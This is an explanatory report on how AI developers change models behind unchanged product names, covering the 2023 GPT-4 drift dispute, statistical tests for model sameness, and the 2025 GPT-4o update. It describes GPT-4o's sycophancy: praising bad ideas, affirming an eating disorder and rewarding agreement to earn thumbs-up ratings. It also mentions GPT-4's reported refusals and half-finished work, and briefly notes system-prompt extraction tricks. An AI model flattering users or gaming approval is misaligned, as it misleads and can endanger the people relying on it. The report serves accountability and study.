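# Unannounced model updates and routing behind stable AI product names

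## What stands behind a model name

Companies that develop large language models sell access to them under names such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Claude Fable 5. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT app, and Anthropic makes the Claude models and apps. Customers choose a product by its name, and researchers publish test results under that name. Each product is built around a model, which uses billions of trained numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Other software determines what text the model receives, how long it works on a problem and, in some products, which of several models responds. The developer can change the weights or the software without changing the name.

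### From a message to an answer

Suppose a tenant opens a chat app, picks a model by name, uploads a lease and types, "Can I keep a dog here?" The app combines the question with other text before sending it to the model. The combined text starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions the tenant usually doesn't see, written by the developer or by an operator (a company that builds its own product on someone else's model). Earlier messages, the lease and the question follow.

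A safety classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous requests, may then screen the text. Some products also have a router, software that selects a model to answer each message. ChatGPT gained one with GPT-5 in August 2025.

The model runs on chips in a data center. It handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a score. Sampling software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting known as temperature controls how often the draw lands on a less likely token. As Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write it, a token with score z_i has at temperature τ the probability

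p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much they write.

Because of the random draw, the tenant could ask the same question twice within a minute and get two different replies from an unchanged system. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of an update.

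### The layers a developer can change

New weights are the most thorough change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates models in ChatGPT. Engineers train a base model on examples of ideal responses and then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this kind in its first year in ChatGPT, all under one name.

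Versions of a model that share a name can differ measurably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released on August 6, gives separate scores for three versions of the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. On hard prompts about gore, the original avoided disallowed content 60% of the time, the May update 80% and the June update 83%. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the figures were 84%, 85% and 97%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores do not show how the models perform in ordinary chats.

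Two versions of a model can have the same name at the same time. According to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI retuned GPT‑5.6 Sol for the Chat part of ChatGPT to make its answers more focused and reduce factual errors, but kept the older version in its Work and Codex products.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, without new training. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the rounded copy is cheaper to run. It can also be less accurate, and Chauvin and colleagues give unannounced quantization as an example of a change that could hurt customers without their knowledge. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, the question arose whether it had quantized the model. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, replied that the weights were the same and not quantized (reported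 in Willison 2025).

A system prompt is plain text, so a company can rewrite it without training the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the core prompts of the Claude chat apps, which the company revises periodically. The revisions do not apply to the API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call the model. Willison (2026) compared the published versions in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a second prompt three months after its first, and Claude Opus 4 got two updates, but neither model got a new version number. The published text is also incomplete. Claude Fable 5.1 could reproduce rules for ending abusive conversations that are not in it. According to the model's output, these rules are in additional blocks that the app adds for particular tools and features.

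Default reasoning effort is a single setting. OpenAI cut the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster replies (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, that March to shorten long waits.

The app also controls how much of a long conversation the model receives. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces forgetful behavior in Claude Code to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The API, which serves the same models to outside developers, was unaffected.

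Routers and fallbacks replace the whole model. A fallback sends a request to another, usually less capable, model when capacity runs out, the user reaches a usage limit, or a classifier flags the request. From March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit got GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI did not list in the app's menu.

Developers can also tighten or loosen the classifiers. OpenAI set GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards to block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and acknowledged that this would interfere with some harmless requests.

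A model name also covers the programs and chips that run the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster for API customers in February 2026 with its weights unchanged. In March and September, the company fixed faults in how its models took in images, and after the September fix it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. The choice of interface can also matter. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a forum post, reports that a fine-tuned model consistently answered some prompts differently through two OpenAI interfaces at temperature 0. The post's explanation, that the newer interface encodes prompts differently, is a guess.

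| Layer | What changes | Who can see it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New post-training produces a different model | The developer | A release note or new identifier, if the developer issues one; a shift in answers across many prompts |
| Numerical precision | The same weights, rounded more coarsely | The developer or hosting company | Slightly different token probabilities; sometimes lower accuracy |
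| System prompt | Instructions placed before the user's message | The developer; the public, where the developer publishes the text | Differences between published versions; a new tone or length |
| Default reasoning effort | How much the model works before answering | Users, if the app displays the setting | Shorter waits and fewer tokens per answer |
| Conversation history | Which earlier messages and reasoning the model receives | The developer | Forgetfulness and repetition |
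| Router and fallback | Which model answers | The developer; users, if the app labels the answer | Jumps in speed, style or quality between messages |
| Safety classifiers | Which requests the system blocks or diverts | Users, when the app displays a block | Refusals, or answers from another model |
| Sampling and serving | Temperature, image handling, chips and their software | The developer | Changed speed; small differences in wording; occasional faults |

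### The same question a week later

Suppose the first answer the tenant got was good: clause 14 of the lease bans animals, but clause 22 lets the landlord consent in writing, so the tenant should ask. The tenant loses the chat and repeats the question the following Monday, with the same lease and the same model name on the screen.

If the developer has since lowered the default reasoning effort, the model may stop at clause 14 and answer no. If the system prompt now includes a request for brief replies, the model may consider both clauses but leave the second out of its two-sentence answer. If the tenant has used up the week's allowance, a smaller fallback model answers and may misread clause 22. In all three cases the tenant reads "no" and cannot tell the cause from the wording. Random variation in an unchanged system could also have produced the same reply.

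### Snapshots and aliases

Software companies that build on a model have a partial remedy in snapshots, which are fixed versions they can request by exact identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the model's developer currently chooses. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, and had moved it to a newer snapshot five times by November 24. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that move automatically to the latest stable version.

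The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that these newer undated names come to point to different snapshots over time.

Developers offer snapshots to API customers because an update that improves a model on average can still break a particular program. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023, in a passage preserved in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Sanders similarly said in 2025 that OpenAI never makes silent changes in the API because they would annoy customers, with the alias chatgpt-4o-latest as the explicit exception. App users normally choose from product names, without dated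 versions. Pinning the weights would also help them less, because the app's prompt, tools and routing would keep changing.

In the 2023 passage, OpenAI promised not to "make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model. Anthropic now makes a narrower promise. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. Anthropic advises customers who notice a difference to suspect the infrastructure first.

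OpenAI still says that snapshots let a customer lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent." The September image repair seems inconsistent with a strict reading of that sentence, since it changed results for customers who kept requesting GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by the same identifiers, though few of them probably minded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists a single undated identifier under snapshots and aliases, so customers can't choose a dated version. They have to take the promise largely on trust. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it is running, could replace some of that trust with proof.

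Snapshots also expire. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. The first GPT-5 snapshot, released in August 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026.

### Four kinds of change

Changes under a stable name also differ in what the developer intended and what it told users. A silent deliberate change is one the developer intends but does not disclose. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came close to this. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not proactively announce the update. It later conceded that its release notes contained too little information.

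Developers often give general notice, meaning they state publicly that a kind of change or routing happens without saying when it affects a given user. The rule about GPT-5.4 mini is one example. Another is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which announced "GPT-6" for the Chat tab in October. Most paying subscribers' chats run on GPT-6 Sol, free users' chats on GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option on GPT-6 Astra. Users can work out which model should answer from the notes, but not from the name "GPT-6" alone.

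Per-response notice is a label or log entry that shows which model or intervention produced an answer. With it, the tenant would have known that a smaller model had read the lease. The retry option for GPT-5.6 is similar, since a user who resends a prompt to a less capable model does so knowingly.

Accidents are changes that the developer did not intend, such as the Claude Code bug. People outside the company may be unable to distinguish them from deliberate changes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings on purpose and a third, Extended, by mistake. The release note explaining both the deliberate and accidental reductions is dated February 4, when OpenAI restored Extended. For those 25 days, subscribers who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before, and only OpenAI could have told them which reductions were intentional.

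### System cards and model specifications

Developers describe how a named model behaves in system cards and release notes. A system card is a report, issued at release, on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI writes them for big launches, while smaller updates may get only a release note. For the card on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards and at the lowest reasoning setting in use. The new version did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, and OpenAI relied on an additional filter outside the model to keep graphic material from users. If OpenAI later changed that filter, users' experience would change even though the published score stayed the same.

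A model specification sets out how the developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. OpenAI considers the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals for training, so the text can influence the weights, but OpenAI updates the two at different times. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May without announcing a Model Spec revision alongside either update, then revised the Model Spec on August 18 without announcing a new model.

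## 2023 and 2024: the dispute over whether GPT-4 had changed, and the first test

The dispute over whether GPT-4 had changed began with users' impressions and OpenAI's denials. By late 2024, researchers had a statistical test for the underlying question of whether two services with the same model name give the same answers.

### Complaints and denials

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of May, complaints that it had deteriorated were common, and one received 947 points on the technology forum Hacker News. In that post, *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, the user behnamoh found GPT-4 much faster than before but thought that its code had more bugs and its answers less depth. Others in the thread suspected OpenAI of saving on computing costs. One commenter suggested that people were noticing flaws as their initial enthusiasm faded, and added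 that this would be hard to check unless someone had already been collecting ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's first answer covered only the API. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee, said, "The models are static there," which Willison (2023) recorded on June 5. Willison noted that Kilpatrick had not mentioned ChatGPT, which probably got updates more often. Many of the complaints were about ChatGPT, so Kilpatrick and the users could both have been right.

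OpenAI did change its API models in June 2023, with notice. On June 13, its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a second GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0613, and said the alias gpt-4 would move to it on June 27. Customers who wanted the March version could request gpt-4-0314.

In July, Barr reported in *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber'* that industry insiders were speculating that OpenAI had radically redesigned GPT-4. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied that the company had not made GPT-4 dumber and that each new version was smarter than the one before. He hypothesized that heavy users start to notice problems they had missed, and according to VentureBeat he asked users to send examples of regressions.

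Users' examples alone could not have settled much of the dispute. In *GPT has been severely downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user wrote that swapping the model under the same name would be fraud but that "no one will be able to prove" it, because the outputs are random samples. Another user reported an improvement, with at least 80% of GPT-4's Rust programs now compiling, up from 10–20% a few weeks earlier.

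### March against June

Within a week of Welinder's post, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. The first version had four tasks: 500 questions about whether a number is prime, 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 467 visual puzzles written as grids of numbers. A revision in October added more tasks and fixed some of the original ones.

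| GPT-4's score on | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing primes (500 primes) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites (500 of each, revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers," with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers," without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
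| The same code after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| Share of sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime-number test made headlines. The researchers had asked the models to reason step by step. Asked whether 17077 is prime, GPT-4's March snapshot listed the possible divisors and correctly concluded that it is. The June snapshot answered only "No". Across all 500 questions, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters in March to about 4 in June. GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved from 7.4% correct to 86.8%.

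The scores covered 500 different numbers, but Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, told *Fortune*'s readers that they showed how often GPT-4 got 17077 right. In the same article, Zou explained more carefully that tuning a model to improve it on some tasks can have unintended effects on others.

The study showed that one routine update to a model, which many customers called by an undated name, could reverse its answers to a whole class of questions. The study could not confirm that OpenAI had changed a model silently, because it compared two versions that OpenAI had announced and dated. It also could not explain the complaints from May, which came before the June snapshot was released.

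### Behavior and capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected that people were misreading the paper. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime".

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which the original had left out. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, while the June version classified almost all of them as composite. Even when a model wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

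That conclusion was slightly too strong. When Chen and colleagues added composites to their own test in October, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its scores on the primes stayed the same, the March snapshot must have recognized about 70% of the composites, and the June snapshot nearly all of them. The results disagreed because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled uniformly from all composites in the range, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March snapshot could probably recognize many of these easy cases as composite, while the June snapshot scored about what it would have by answering "no" every time.

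Narayanan and Kapoor's broader distinction between capability and behavior has held up better. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first phase, which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. Behavior should therefore vary between updates while capabilities stay roughly the same. This account fitted 2023 better than it fits today, since developers now use reinforcement learning after pre-training to teach models much of their skill in mathematics and programming.

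Between the March and June snapshots, GPT-4 became better at writing programs but worse at following an instruction about how to present them. The prompt asked for code only, and the June snapshot put formatting marks around its programs. A chat window would use these marks to display the code in a box, but the LeetCode checker could not run programs that included them. The first version of the paper counted these programs as failures. After the researchers removed the extra text, June's programs passed the tests more often than March's, 70% against 52%.

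The happy-number task supports the same conclusion. (A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Without a request for reasoning, the two snapshots did about equally badly. With one, the March version gained 57 percentage points and the June version only 3. Most of the drop therefore occurred because a familiar prompt no longer helped much. This comparison doesn't show whether another prompt would have restored the June version's score.

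The distinction matters little to a customer whose software has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that people spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work, and that a change in behavior can undo that effort as thoroughly as a lost capability. An average score can also hide the damage. On the medical questions, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update had corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

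Random sampling cannot explain shifts this large. Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on 1,506 opinion-survey questions. Answers differed between repeat runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but on 27% between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats those repeat runs as the closest published precedent for its own check against false alarms. It also notes that Chen and colleagues never stated how small a change their method could detect.

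OpenAI responded on July 20 by updating its June announcement to acknowledge that performance on some tasks might get worse. It also postponed the shutdown of the March snapshots from September to June 2024 at the earliest. A spokesperson declined to comment on the study for Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the researchers were not alleging deliberate degradation. Willison, who doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story.

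### The "lazy" GPT-4

A second wave of complaints came late in 2023, after OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of the model. Users said that ChatGPT refused tasks or left them half finished, especially when they asked for code. On December 8 the company's ChatGPT account replied that OpenAI had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier," had not updated the model since November 11, and had not intended the effect. A follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, said that the model had not changed itself, but that some prompts might have got worse and customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

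If so, the November 11 update could have been the cause. OpenAI did not say it was, but a fault that takes weeks to notice would produce complaints well after the last change. Further posts, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, described why the company might miss such a fault. Training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and how readily they refuse requests. Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests, as well as A/B tests that give different users different versions and compare the results. It then judges whether the new model is better for users overall, so a model can pass and still do worse on a minority of prompts.

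Users also proposed the "winter break hypothesis," that the model might have learned to do less work in December, as people do, because ChatGPT's system prompt contained the current date. Rob Lynch, a product manager, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API with two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. Across 477 answers for each date, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap in samples of that size, but the researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce it, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. Even if the effect was real, answers that are 5% shorter would not explain refusals. The date could still affect answers in principle, because it changes the model's input even when the weights are fixed.

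OpenAI responded with another snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview. The January 25 announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024), described it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and intended to reduce "laziness." *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in February that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy. OpenAI had thus treated the reported laziness as a real defect, but it had not published a measurement of it or explained its cause.

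### A test for sameness

A swap can be proved despite random sampling, contrary to what the forum user thought. Although a single answer proves little, a statistician can collect many answers, estimate how often the model gives each reply, and compare those frequencies with the frequencies in another set of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) worked out how to do this for long, free-form text.

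The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects answers from two sources. One is a reference, with answer distribution P. The other is the service under test, with distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that the two are identical. If π(x) is the share of the test that uses prompt x, then for every prompt x and answer y

H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x).

To measure how far the samples depart from this, the test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, k, a rule that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Let p and p′ be two independent answers from the reference, and q and q′ two from the service. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as a squared distance:

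MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where E means the average over many draws. The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the third measures how similar they are across the two sources. When P and Q are the same, answers are as similar across the sources as within them, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a researcher asks both sources whether the tenant may keep a dog and allows only "yes" or "no." The reference returns "yes" 80% of the time and the service 50%. The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

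- Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- An answer from each source matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

In practice the researcher sees only samples, which differ a little even when the sources are identical. To allow for this, the researcher can pool all the answers, then repeatedly shuffle them, split them into two new groups and recompute the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Suppose each source gives ten answers, with eight yes from one and five yes from the other. About 35% of shuffles then give a value at least as large, which is too many to conclude that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle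 in 10,000 does.

Long answers need a different kernel, because two 50-token replies almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "yes, if the landlord agrees" and "yes, if the owner agrees" match at four positions out of five. This kernel compares only the mix of tokens at each position, not how they combine, so it can't distinguish a source that returns "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that returns "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability.

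The researchers first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves, either by quantizing them to various degrees or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. They used sets of 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and capped the answers at 50 tokens. With the false-alarm rate set at 5% and an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a real difference about three times in four.

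Results varied widely around the median. The test always caught 8-bit rounding in Meta's Llama 3 70B, but caught it only 8% of the time in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate. It was better at detecting fine-tuning. After one short pass of extra training, it caught the change more than half the time, even when the researchers had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. Zou had warned in 2023 that changing a model for one purpose could have this kind of side effect elsewhere.

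### Thirty-one Llama services

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to copies they run on their own machines. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 such endpoints (one company's service for one model) across nine companies and four models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at two common levels of precision and flagged it only if it differed from both.

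Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The audits were cheap, with a single set of prompts costing between $0.14 and $0.93 on the most expensive endpoint. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

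A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. Quantization, a watermark, a wrong temperature or a different hidden prompt could each be responsible. Larger distances tended to go with larger gaps in programming accuracy, but the relationship was moderate (R² = 0.39). Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. A model can also pass after being altered. The test did not flag Together AI's models, which the company openly said it quantized.

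### The missing reference copy

All of this depended on Meta's weights, which Gao and colleagues ran on their own hardware to collect up to 15,000 answers per prompt as a reference. They also had to reproduce the text that providers place around a user's message, because a mismatch would have made honest providers appear to be serving a different model. The standard wrapper for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but the token counts that the providers reported did not match it, so the researchers used the older wrapper without a date.

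Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4, because the company has never released the model's weights. Outsiders can sample a closed model as easily as an open one, and the paper sampled five of OpenAI's, but they have no independent copy to compare the answers with. An older snapshot is a poor substitute because OpenAI serves that too, and customers must trust that it hasn't changed.

The paper's alternative is to use the service's own earlier answers as the reference. This can reveal a change over time if someone has already saved enough answers to the same prompts under the same settings, but it cannot show that the first batch came from the advertised model. The users who complained in May 2023 had no such archive. Starting one in 2024 would have cost a few dollars, and its baseline would have been whichever model OpenAI was serving that day.

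## February to July 2025: the GPT-4o update and the edits to Grok's prompt

Users who complained about GPT-4 in 2023 never got a full explanation, but in 2025 two developers gave much fuller accounts of sudden changes in their chatbots. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's increased flattery to a new round of training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed Grok's bizarre political replies to edits in the system prompt. OpenAI then promised users better notice of updates, and xAI began publishing its prompts.

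### Five days of flattery

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces its reply to a Reddit user who had proposed a business selling excrement on a stick. The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them.

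This behavior is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model makes its answers look better to the people judging them without improving them. OpenAI found that the new GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published at the end of April.

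OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to a post by Altman reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

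At first, people outside OpenAI could examine only the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that GPT-4o had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had found an "antidote." In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had saved both prompts. A user known as elder_plinius had saved them, using tricks that make a model recite its instructions. OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe" in the old prompt and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one.

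OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording was not the cause, and other observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The edit was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the weights. Outsiders could read the prompt and had correctly identified the edit, which made the old wording look like the obvious cause.

### How the new training favored flattery

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec, and that users like. How heavily it weights each of these signals shapes the finished model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

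OpenAI has not published its scores or its formula, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how such an addition can change a model. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example plans to move the dog in without telling the landlord, and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. A candid answer warns that the lease requires consent. A flattering answer admires the tenant's initiative. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share s of the total reward, the scores are

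R(candid) = 0.8(1 − s) + 0.4s

R(flattering) = 0.5(1 − s) + 0.9s.

With s at 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering answer 0.58. With s at 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. The scores are equal at s = 0.375, and above that value training makes flattery more likely instead of less. This can happen even if neither signal is faulty. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement.

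The example also suggests why separate tests could miss the problem. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. The April candidates included better use of feedback, memory changes and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. If s started at zero and two adjustments each added 0.2, the candid answer would stay ahead with either one alone, but the flattering answer would lead with both.

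OpenAI similarly believed that the changes had jointly weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

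A new prompt could only partly correct the sycophancy that training had produced in the model. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued that the behavior was by then embedded in the weights and that OpenAI could not simply switch it off. OpenAI edited the prompt and then fully rolled back the update, which is consistent with his argument.

### Why the review did not stop the launch

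The update had passed through a review with several steps. The table summarizes what OpenAI disclosed about them.

| Step | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in long conversations | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
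| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not asked its testers to look for it. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. The company also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used those evaluations more to track long-term progress than to block a release.

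OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite the unease of a few experienced testers. A week later, it said this had been the wrong call.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A good result showed that the training had worked, not that the answers were good for users. The safety tests concentrated on users who intend harm, so they gave less attention to people who would mainly harm themselves, such as someone asking for praise of an eating disorder.

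Still, the users in the A/B test may really have preferred the new model. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, noted that the developers complaining on Twitter were not typical users and that only OpenAI knew how everyone else felt. He found it plausible that many people loved the validation. He attributed the backlash to how clumsily GPT-4o flattered people, and thought AI companies would still have an incentive to build models that did it more skillfully. If he is right, subtler flattery could last much longer than five days, because fewer users would complain.

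OpenAI's remedies partly address this. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow behavior problems to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. How well these measures would detect subtler flattery depends largely on the new tests, which the announcement did not describe.

### The announcement and the promise

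The April update was one of a series released under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI's model release notes list six general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, some in much more detail than others. In August 2024, the company wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring such differences was still a research problem. The January 2025 version used more emojis, and the March version used fewer.

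Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes for the March version amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI's page now has several paragraphs about that update, so someone reading it today might think users had more information at the time than Willison could find.

The April update was also partly announced. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality," according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The release note, which The Decoder described on April 26, listed changes to memory and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds," intended to make the model more proactive. Neither the post nor the note warned users to expect flattery, although Altman conceded at about the same time that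 the model still "glazes too much," meaning it overpraises. His "still" implies that the earlier version had a milder form of the fault.

ChatGPT users who had picked GPT-4o could not choose the March version and had to wait for OpenAI to reverse the update. Neowin reported that the April version was not yet available through the API. Even if it had been, software that requested a dated snapshot would have been unaffected.

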